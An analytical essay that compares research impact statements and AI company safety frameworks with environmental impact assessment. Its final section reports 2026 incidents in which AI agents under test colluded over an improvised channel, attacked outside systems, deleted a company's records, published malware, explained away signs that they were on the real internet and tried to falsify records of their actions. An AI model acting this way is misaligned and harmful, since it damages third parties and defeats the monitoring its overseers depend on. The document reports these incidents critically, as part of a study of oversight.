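- Would the tutors neglect students who were likely to drop out? If the designers rewarded the system for keeping students engaged, it could get the best score by concentrating on those who were easiest to keep. The researchers replied that solving this problem was one of the project's aims, and promised to consult experts on fairness in education.

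The panel accepted these answers. Its third question is a good example of foresight, because the panel identified who might suffer and how before anyone had built the system. The answers are less impressive. Designing for a classroom with a teacher present is a real constraint that others can check, but a team can consult experts without changing anything, and the evidence about teachers' jobs was another argument that the harm was unlikely.

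A second team made a weaker promise. It was developing sensors to detect stress at work and recognised that oppressive employers could use them to monitor staff, but at first it offered only to take privacy seriously. After further discussion, the researchers promised to explain their privacy protections, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. That might influence other developers, but it would not stop an employer from building the sensors without the protections.

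Bernstein and colleagues don't say whether either team kept its promises. They were arranging for researchers to report on those promises in the annual updates that HAI requires.

### What the researchers said had changed

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who helped found the review, and his colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and heard back from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those the panel had cleared immediately would do so only if required. Bernstein said in the *Q&A* that he had expected complaints about red tape.

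The 58% applies only to those who answered. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't reply, the share would be about 38%. "Influenced" is also a vague word, and a researcher who had just received a grant through the process might apply it generously. Interviews with 16 of the researchers give a more precise picture:

| Did the review change the project's design? | Researchers |
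|---|---|
| Yes, and they could name a concrete change | 4 |
| Not yet, but they expected it to shape the project | 6 |
| No, because they had already collected the data | 1 |
| No | 5 |

Two of the four described major changes. One engineer's team was studying well-being in buildings and was considering making privacy its main research question instead. Another researcher had changed how their team worked with local experts.

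Four out of 16 is 25%, much less than 58% and not far above the 17% of traced ICLR papers whose methods or procedures changed after an ethics flag. The Stanford and ICLR figures are hard to compare because the first comes from interviews and the second from later versions of papers, and because the panel had little concern about many of the Stanford projects. The Stanford figure could also rise to 63% if all six early-stage researchers later made changes. The case of the researcher who had already collected the data is slight evidence for asking early, and suggests that even a grant application can be too late.

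The proposals provide better evidence that outside readers notice more. Panel members raised an issue missing from the researchers' statement for 26 of the 35 seed grants, including 18 of the 25 they cleared without asking for a reply. Some of these teams had probably thought of the issue and left it out of a short statement. One engineer complained that the panel kept asking "have you thought of X?" when the team mostly had. Eight of the 16 interviewees said the process had raised issues that were new to them, which is probably a fairer estimate of how often it helped. The panel was better at finding problems than solving them, and suggested specific mitigations for only six proposals.

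Some researchers tried harder because they knew the panel would read their statement. One engineer's team didn't want to embarrass itself by missing an obvious harm, so it decided to "sit down and spend two hours" thinking of bad uses for its technology. Most of the NeurIPS authors surveyed in 2020 had spent less time than that.

None of this shows what the researchers would have done without the review. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand and had no comparison group. A few participants said they had applied to HAI partly because of the review, so the group may have been unusually interested in ethics. HAI's applicants can't skip the review, but researchers who dislike it can look for funding elsewhere.

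### The review since its first year

In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals by November 2024, from more than 250 researchers and worth over $67 million. Bias had come up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. By comparison, only 24% of the sampled NeurIPS statements from 2020 mentioned bias. The Stanford figures include risks that the panel raised, and HAI may fund more applied work, so the better process explains only part of the difference. None of the seven common risks in the submission involves AI systems escaping human control.

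The submission describes one case in which the process helped researchers identify a severe danger. Their team wanted to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While using the examples in the statement template, they realised that somebody could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. This led the panel to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

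This result is impressive, but the people who run the review chose the example to recommend their approach to another funder. They don't give an updated count of projects that changed or any evidence on whether researchers kept their promises.

The review introduced the template with examples because several of the first researchers had found the original instructions vague. Its guidance for applicants, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, lists four common risks and gives an example of a mitigation for each. Two of the examples closely resemble the promises made by the tutoring and stress-sensing teams. One is to use the "bully pulpit" of Stanford to promote privacy in papers and talks. The examples help applicants who don't know where to start, but a team could also copy them. One researcher interviewed in the first year had asked for more guidance but warned that statements could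 become "template-y".

The review also depends on professors' time. Magnus called scale the biggest challenge, since reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that staff or junior researchers could screen the proposals first, which might halve the number that professors have to read. Even then, a panel like this could not cover a conference with more than 9,000 submissions. Stanford researchers have nonetheless asked the panel to look at additional projects outside the formal grant process, according to The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper.

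### A template for researchers in industry

Researchers at technology companies rarely have such a panel. Deng and colleagues, whose interviews had shown how often these researchers misunderstood the question, designed a Societal Impact Assessment template for them. They revised it through seven versions with the 25 researchers they had interviewed and 16 people with experience of impact assessments or responsible computing. An introductory video explains that the template is not about the people who take part in a study. The template itself has 16 questions in four sections:

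1. Background: what the project is, in plain language, and what the team will release, such as code or data.
2. Intended uses, especially in the company's own products.
3. Potential impact: who might be affected, what good the research could do, and what harm could come from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse or using it as intended.
4. Mitigation: how likely and how serious each harm is, when it might happen, which harms matter most and who should deal with them.

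These questions cover several things that conference authors tend to leave out, such as timing and harm from intended use, but they take a while to answer. In a one-week trial, 15 research interns at a large US technology company spent an average of 81 minutes on the template, with times ranging from 25 minutes to two and a half hours.

Twelve of the 15 agreed that the template had convinced them, or "further convinced" them, that they should consider the harms of their research. Someone who was already convinced could easily agree with that. The result was more definite for one intern, who had assumed that the technology they were developing for blind people could do no harm, but found unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

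All 15 said they would recommend the template to others, but eight did not agree that they would use it again. Seven did not find its length suitable, and seven were unsure whether it suited their field or thought it did not. An intern who worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, wrote 147 words in 25 minutes and said that most of the questions about impact did not apply. Others wanted more help judging how likely a harm was and deciding what to do about it.

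The trial measured what interns thought of the template after using it once. Deng and colleagues did not compare these interns with others who had no template, or check whether the harms the interns named were realistic.

Who reads the answers may matter as much as the questions. One expert told Deng and colleagues that assessments at their organisation improved drastically once researchers knew that their managers and some executives would see them. But managers can also discourage honesty, as happened with the face-swapping program.

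### Software that suggests harms

Researchers have also built software for people who can't think of any harms. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several examples. BLIP collects and summarises harms from online articles about technology. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how an AI system could fail and whom the failure would affect. ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. RiskLens itself ranks past incidents by how closely they match a new product. Farsight finds news reports of similar incidents and also generates possible uses, the people affected and the harms to them.

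*Farsight* (2024) reports a controlled test with 42 Google employees, mostly software engineers and product managers. Without help, they first listed the possible harms of a program that shortens emails. Each then assessed a program that detects abusive text, using a randomly assigned aid: the Farsight tool, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice with a list of 20 types of harm. Finally, they listed the harms of a program that summarises articles, again without help.

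In the final exercise, people who had used Farsight named an average of 2.4 more harms than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more. People who had used the written guide did not improve. This is much stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey because it measures what people could do on their own. But the final exercise came soon after the training and involved a similar program, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to different programs.

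It is less clear whether the harms people named were also more likely or more severe. Seven raters, who did not know which aid each person had used, judged both, and the average ratings did not change. However, the raters barely agreed with one another, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A longer list of the same average quality would still be useful, since it should include more of the harms that matter.

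Many people who used the written guide said it had changed how they thought about harm, and some described the list as a "mental checklist", yet they named no more harms than before. The same could be true of the interns who liked the template. However, counting harms may miss part of the benefit, because users of the guide did start to think more about high-stakes uses and people affected indirectly.

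### People who don't want to be asked

People who volunteer to test such tools may already care about preventing harm. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, suspect that this has made earlier tools look more effective than they would be for other people. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) In 2023 they observed a technology organisation whose governance staff offered templates, training and personal coaching. Most data scientists ignored the templates, and one team filled them in afterwards only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

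Nahar and colleagues then tested whether stories would work better. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, they advertised the study as being about how people evaluate machine learning and screened out those with a strong interest in responsible AI. Five of the 29 participants were still already committed to it. Each participant assessed their own project for one kind of harm without help, then for another kind after reading two short stories, written by a language model, about how the project could hurt someone.

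The researchers randomly gave some participants plain stories and others vivid ones, designed to be surprising, concrete and severe. In one vivid story, maintenance software delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift then breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

| Average per participant | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, without and then with stories | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
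| Harms named, without and then with stories | 1.5, then 1.3 | 1.3, then 2.3 |
| New categories of harm named with stories | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The plain stories made almost no difference. Participants skimmed them, and one asked to copy and paste a story as the answer. The vivid stories tripled the time people spent and led them to name more kinds of harm. Practice can't explain the difference between the groups, because both read their stories before the second task.

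Some of the additional harms may have come directly from the stories, though, since Nahar and colleagues didn't test participants again without them. They also chose the stories for severity and surprise rather than probability, and didn't rate how likely the participants' harms were. One participant, who worked on generating computer code, called a story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible". The participant later admitted that such a system could work less well on code that wasn't in English, a more ordinary harm and probably a more useful one to notice.

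Nahar and colleagues contacted 25 of the participants two months later, and nine replied. All six respondents who had read vivid stories reported changes to their work, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or checking data more strictly. None of the three who had read plain stories described a concrete change. But people who had changed their work had more reason to reply, and the other 16 may have changed nothing.

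## How far does the comparison with environmental assessment hold?

The case for learning from environmental assessment rests on three features that dam projects and machine learning papers share. The party that wants to go ahead writes the forecast, the harm falls mostly on other people, and the writer knows more about the work than anyone who might check it. A company that builds a dam has the engineering plans, while people downstream bear most of the risk. A team that publishes a method for copying voices knows how much recorded speech the method needs, and it won't lose money when somebody uses a copied voice to deceive a bank. If these features explain why environmental forecasts are so often vague, we should expect conference impact statements to be vague too.

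Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, makes this argument more carefully for software that makes or supports decisions, such as hiring systems. Selbst argues that impact assessments are most useful when a project's effects on society are unknown and hard to measure, when its builders have the expertise to estimate them but too little reason to do so, and when the public has no other way to find out. Commercial software fits this description well because companies develop it in secret, but a published paper fits it less well because outsiders can read how the method works and look for harms themselves.

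Researchers may also lack the expertise to predict social harms. Prunkl and colleagues think AI researchers are well placed to spot a method's likely applications and technical limits, but point out that few have any training in predicting social effects. They cite a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects in their grant applications. Very few mentioned environmental effects and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt out of their depth. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines, as dam builders normally do.

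### A gas field and a paper

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report on impact assessment in several fields, describes an ordinary American case. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who recorded the condition of the air, soil and water and looked for rare species and archaeological remains. They compared the plan with a smaller version and with no drilling at all. The federal Bureau of Land Management published the assessment, took comments from the public and then issued the permit. A conference paper differs at almost every step:

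| | Gas wells in Wyoming | Machine learning paper |
|---|---|---|
| Where the effects occur | On and around 1,840 acres | Wherever anyone uses the method |
| Who writes the forecast | Specialists the company hires | The researchers |
| What they compare the project with | The surveyed site, a smaller plan and no wells | Nothing, under the usual rules |
| When they write it | Before drilling | After the research |
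| Who can object | Any member of the public, and opponents can sue | Mainly the conference's reviewers |

### Harm without a location

Assessors of a gas field can visit the people who live near it. Researchers who publish a face recognition method have no equivalent group to visit, since a shop in one country and a police force in another could both use the method without telling them. This makes conference statements worse as forecasts, and it makes follow-up very difficult because nobody has a list of the places to check. It also makes a good statement more valuable, because an accurate warning could help everyone who uses the method rather than only the people near one site.

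Environmental law also has trouble with distant effects. The Supreme Court's decision on the Utah railway excused US agencies from studying separate projects. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that it also excused them from studying projects outside their control. Most harm from a general method is likewise outside the researchers' control, since somebody else has to build a product with it first. If a conference copied the Court's rule, many authors would have nothing to write about in their impact statements. ICML's exemption for speculative uses is already a partial step toward such a rule.

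### Nothing to measure against

Environmental assessors estimate a project's impact as the difference between, for example, how polluted a river will be with the project and how polluted it would be without it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, call this as much a thought experiment as an empirical exercise, but the assessors can at least measure the river before they start.

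An author has no such baseline, and the future without the paper is harder to imagine. If a rival team would have published the same method three months later, the paper's main effect is to bring both its benefits and its harms forward by three months. An author may greatly overstate the paper's effect by overlooking this, or may use it as an excuse. The lack of a baseline makes conference statements less reliable for predicting how large a harm will be.

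AI impact statements could be better than environmental assessments at naming harm, because measurement can distract people from it. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a stand-in for harm that institutions adopt because they can measure it and act on it. For example, environmental assessors typically measure the pollutants in a river, not the illnesses those pollutants cause. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials used software to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The software predicted whether somebody would report the child again and whether officials would place the child in foster care, neither of which is abuse. A family that attracts more official attention could therefore get a higher risk score without being more dangerous.

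An author with no data to report can still describe a harm in ordinary words, but few seem to have done so. Bias was among the most common themes in the 2020 statements, perhaps partly because computer scientists have many ready-made measures for it, though the conference's own prompts probably mattered too. Those measures miss a great deal. A test of accuracy would detect the kind of mistake that can lead to a wrongful arrest, but Data & Society points out that face recognition can also frighten people away from a protest when it works perfectly.

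### Who defines an impact

Since an impact is a stand-in, somebody has to choose it. Metcalf and colleagues describe a case where that choice belonged to the organisation under scrutiny. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a consulting firm to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of playing a key part in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The firm followed the accepted guidelines and listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression. Its report did not mention the refugee crisis, and it mentioned genocide twice, in describing what Facebook had done to prevent it and how the company could help victims.

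Metcalf and colleagues conclude that an assessment creates accountability only if its writer must answer to a separate body with the power to demand changes. In Wyoming, that body was the Bureau of Land Management. In Myanmar, Facebook had to answer only to itself and to public opinion, although it removed some accounts linked to the military.

A conference falls between these cases. Its reviewers are independent of a paper's authors and can influence whether the paper is published, but they usually belong to the same profession and may have the same blind spots. The people a technology could harm have no part in the process. Conference statements will therefore probably work less well than environmental ones, at least where an agency takes public comments seriously.

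Metcalf and colleagues also describe a problem in both fields that they call the "assessor's regress". We would need a full list of the harms to know whether an assessment has found them all, but we get that list by doing an assessment. They think the only way out is agreement among people with different expertise, including those whom the system affects. They offer no test of whether wider participation finds more harms. Stanford's experience gives them some support, since its mixed panel raised issues missing from most of the researchers' statements.

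### After the research and before the release

Environmental assessment takes place while a project is still being planned, but researchers write a conference statement when most of their work is done. The ethics checks at some computer networking conferences, which Prunkl and colleagues compare with these statements, also come late. This difference in timing is probably the one that most limits a statement's effect on the research. A developer can still move a road that exists only on a map, but a researcher who finds a problem the week before a deadline would have to repeat months of work.

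Writing impact statements late in a project has one advantage. Data & Society lists premature assessment among the ways an assessment can fail, because assessors may have to judge a system before its designers have settled its important features. By the time authors write a conference statement, they have a working method to test. The team that measured how well a detector caught their altered photographs could not have done so in a grant proposal. Authors can also still decide whether to release their code and data. So we should expect conference statements to be worse at changing a project's design but potentially better at describing how the finished method fails.

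US courts have had to decide when research requires an environmental impact statement. In the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission was developing the fast breeder, a new type of nuclear reactor that can produce more fuel than it uses. A trial court held that the commission did not yet owe a statement for the programme because it was still in research and development, as Judge J. Skelly Wright recounted on appeal. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973) that NEPA requires statements for major federal research programmes. The court reasoned that an agency need not foresee the unforeseeable, but it can't avoid writing a statement just because it requires some forecasting.

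Earlier lawsuits had mostly concerned single projects, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973). The breeder reactor case concerned a development program, so it is a closer precedent for AI research than a case about a dam, and it undermines the common excuse that research is too early to assess. But the breeder reactor had one sponsor, one budget and a specific purpose, while a conference receives papers from thousands of teams with no common sponsor, budget or purpose.

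### Nobody to sue

Someone who thinks a paper's impact statement is misleading can write to the authors or complain in public, but can't take them to court. Data & Society uses the term "toothless forum" for a body that lacks the power to require changes.

Conferences may hesitate to use even the power they have. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 paper on internet censorship for which researchers collected data through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge or consent. After long debates, the conference's committee published the paper with a statement noting the ethical controversy. Researchers had not agreed on what was acceptable, so it was hard for a committee of researchers to enforce a standard, whereas a court would have had a statute to apply.

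The absence of lawsuits should, however, let authors be brief and frank. They don't face opponents who treat an assessment as "a blunt and haphazard tool", as the Supreme Court described NEPA in its railway decision (quoted in Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of NEPA's Analysis*, 2025). But most authors have used this freedom to write very little, so on balance the absence of lawsuits makes conference statements worse.

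Outsiders can sometimes apply pressure without legal power. Metcalf and colleagues describe Gender Shades, a study that found commercial face analysis systems were least accurate for darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later found significantly less bias in the systems the first study had named than in others it had not. The companies selling those systems had customers and reputations to protect. Researchers who publish a general method have less to lose, and an outsider would find it harder to connect a particular harm to their paper.

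### What Selbst expects inside companies

Selbst distinguishes two goals of an impact assessment. One is to make builders think about harm early enough to prevent it. The other is to record what they decided and why, so that the public and policymakers can learn from it. Selbst expects early thinking about harm to succeed only in organisations that feel a social obligation, but thinks the record can make assessments worthwhile whatever an organisation's motives.

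Companies tend to turn legal duties into questions of cost and risk. Selbst cites research on employment law, in which firms preferred to talk about diversity, which they could justify on business grounds, rather than discrimination. They also set up offices and training courses that courts came to accept as signs of compliance, even where the workplace had not become fairer. A company could treat an impact assessment the same way. The records that assessments produce are less vulnerable to this problem, because policymakers can learn from many companies' accounts even if some are incomplete.

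This part of the comparison probably carries over to conferences, where authors can also comply without thinking. The hope for records is harder to transfer because Selbst has in mind a legal duty and a regulator who collects the results, and no regulator collects conference statements. Policymakers could still read the statements, since they are public, but one made up of stock phrases doesn't record any decision.

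It also matters whether an assessment uses open or fixed questions. Selbst criticises Canada's assessment for government software, which produces a risk score from about 60 mostly multiple-choice questions, because fixed questions can only cover problems that somebody already knows about. Selbst illustrates this with a satirical paper about an algorithm that chooses which elderly people to turn into food and passes checks for fairness, accountability and transparency. By Selbst's standard, the open question that NeurIPS asked in 2020 was better than the checklist that replaced it. But the answers to it suggest that an open question is of limited use unless somebody reads the reply and can ask for more.

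### Many small contributions

Environmental lawyers have long recognised that projects can be harmless individually but harmful together, as when a hundred docks destroy a shoreline that one dock would barely affect. For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, US federal regulations therefore required agencies to consider a project's cumulative effects, meaning its effects added to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future projects.

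AI theorists often say their paper adds no new harm. Suppose each of 1,000 papers makes AI systems 0.1% more capable on some measure, and the gains multiply. Each author can honestly call their own contribution negligible, yet together the papers make the systems about 2.7 times as capable. If more capable systems do more damage, the authors have contributed to harm that appears in none of their statements. Metcalf and colleagues describe the harms of algorithmic systems as "dispersed and aggregate", and those harms are also hard to assess for this reason.

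The idea of cumulative effects rebuts the argument that a contribution is too small to mention, but not two other arguments that theorists can make. They might say that somebody else would soon have proved the same result, so withholding the paper would change little. They might also say that nobody can foresee what people will build with the result, and environmental law requires assessment only of reasonably foreseeable effects. Benefits accumulate too, so a large total effect is not necessarily harmful.

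Cumulative effects are also easier to handle on a shoreline than in AI research, though the Army Corps of Engineers rejected a procedure for assessing them even for shorelines. Biologists can estimate how much habitat is left, and an authority can refuse a permit for the next dock. There is no agreed measure of how much more AI capability society can safely absorb, and theoretical research doesn't require a permit.

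Conference statements are therefore likely to do worse than environmental ones on cumulative harm, especially because NeurIPS and ICML guidance exempts papers on general methods from discussing much of it. Asking every theorist to describe the same total effect would not help, because it would produce hundreds of nearly identical paragraphs. The breeder reactor case suggests assessing a whole programme of research at once. Conference organisers are better placed to do this than any single author, because they see thousands of papers together and can tell which lines of research are growing.

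## What have the risk disclosures required of AI companies shown?

A large AI company is more like the fast breeder programme than a conference is, because it has one budget, decides what to build and can stop a project. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that make the biggest AI companies disclose how they assess severe risks. The main document is a safety framework, in which a company says how it will assess and limit such risks from its models. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. These disclosures make it possible to compare what people had written about this harm with what happened.

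### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which mitigations are good enough, but each company must follow the framework it publishes.

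The law covers only catastrophic risks, those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

When one of these companies releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain the summaries sent to the office.

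The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's law. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics, which may make it easier for the state to challenge a vague framework. An amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final version also leaves out the audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

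Illinois kept the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect in January 2027, but companies don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions.

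The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that these audits check companies against their own standards. A company that makes weak promises and keeps them could therefore pass. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of the state's SB 53 would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

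The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to DLA Piper (2025). Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies that sign it agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. These documents must cover at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another adequate way.

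| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | State officials, no compulsory audit | State officials, no compulsory audit | An annual auditor from 2028, and state officials | The AI Office, and often outside evaluators under the code |
| What the public can read | Framework and summaries of model assessments | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where the code considers them necessary |
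| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all four places, the company assesses its own work. The state penalties are small: $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be required to have a framework. Only a state's attorney general can seek penalties for a poor framework or a broken promise, whereas opponents of a dam can themselves sue over its environmental impact statement.

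### How specific the frameworks are

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, specified the level of capability at which it would pause development, or explained how it would look for risks nobody had yet thought of.

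The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked experts to grade seven companies for its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. The experts considered company policies, published test results and other evidence. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Only three companies had reported substantive tests for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

Both groups want stricter rules, and their criteria reflect that. A company may also do more than it writes down. The two assessments came before California's law took effect, so they can't show whether the law made the frameworks more specific. Scoring the 2026 versions against the same 65 criteria could test that.

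The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers what happens inside companies rather than what they publish. It found that companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that the systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool them. It also found that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the tasks or appear to have completed them. OpenAI's agents took such actions on a large scale a few weeks after the report.

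### What the agents did

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised. Roughly 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked.

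In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents from its own security tests, each involving a single agent. Each time, the model Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records.

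Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The faulty setup can't fully explain this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 was meant to have internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

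### Had anyone foreseen it?

California's legislators and OpenAI had anticipated, in general terms, attacks like the one on Hugging Face. In 2025, the legislators included unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from control in their definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI had said it was planning as though each new model could reach a "high" level of cyber capability, according to Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*. The same article quotes the more reassuring view that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". Hugging Face did catch the attack, but only after the agents had got into parts of its main systems.

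OpenAI's engineers had also thought about agents reaching the internet. The company's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, lists uncontrolled network activity among the risks the test environment was supposed to prevent. But the engineers had not expected agents to use a shared software service to communicate.

Anthropic had come closest to identifying the behaviour, having reported milder examples in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model. One model had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical, and another had searched for users' login details. But Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the four incidents. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

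None of these warnings was specific enough to count as foresight in the sense used so far. A reader of the system cards could have learned that Claude was sometimes reckless, but not that this recklessness could harm an outside company during Anthropic's own routine safety tests, as it later did.

Giving that warning was harder than it looks in hindsight. But when Anthropic built a test that imitated the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models were in about 30%. A problem that common would have been easy to find if someone had thought of the test earlier.

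### Did the safeguards follow?

At OpenAI the problem was less a lack of imagination than a failure to act on what staff had seen. The company's report describes a series of warning signs:

1. In mid-May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in the shared service.
2. On 26 May agents used that service to reach the internet. At about the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access.
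3. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of security test, and advised that the test did not have to stop.
4. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew about.
5. On 7 July the tests resumed. The next day agents got out through a different weakness.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise in early July how much the agents' messages mattered. A published framework can't help much if the people who see a warning sign don't know that it matters, or if nobody has told them when to stop a test.

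Both companies had safeguards that would probably have helped, but these protected customers and were switched off for the tests. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have classified the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. Testing models without such filters is reasonable because the aim is to measure what a model can do without them. But it also makes the tests more dangerous than ordinary use, so they have a greater need for their own risk assessment.

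OpenAI's framework had a gap in the same place. The April 2025 version required safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, but required them during development only for models at the next level, "critical". The model most responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company has since tightened its controls on research, but it was still unclear whether the next version of the framework would make the tighter controls permanent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

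### What the laws would have revealed

California's law was already in force during the attack on Hugging Face, but the public would have learned very little from the disclosures it requires. A company must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, which OpenAI never did with its prototype. The summaries about internal use might have mentioned the danger, but they are confidential, so nobody outside can check.

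The duty to report incidents is also narrow. California, New York and Illinois recognize the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three kinds require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophe as the law defines it. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

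OpenAI's incident might qualify under the fourth. Wijk and colleagues found that agents worked on ways to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts examined. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so those probably don't qualify. On this reading, a model could break into a real company and delete its data without its developer having to report this to the state.

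A reporting deadline also has no effect until the company notices the incident. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August, after an earlier search had missed it.

It isn't clear how far the duties extend under EU law. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but signatories to the code are expected to consider risks over a model's whole life.

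Most of what the public knows therefore comes from what the two AI companies chose to publish and from Hugging Face, which detected and disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The companies' first explanations were not always right. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

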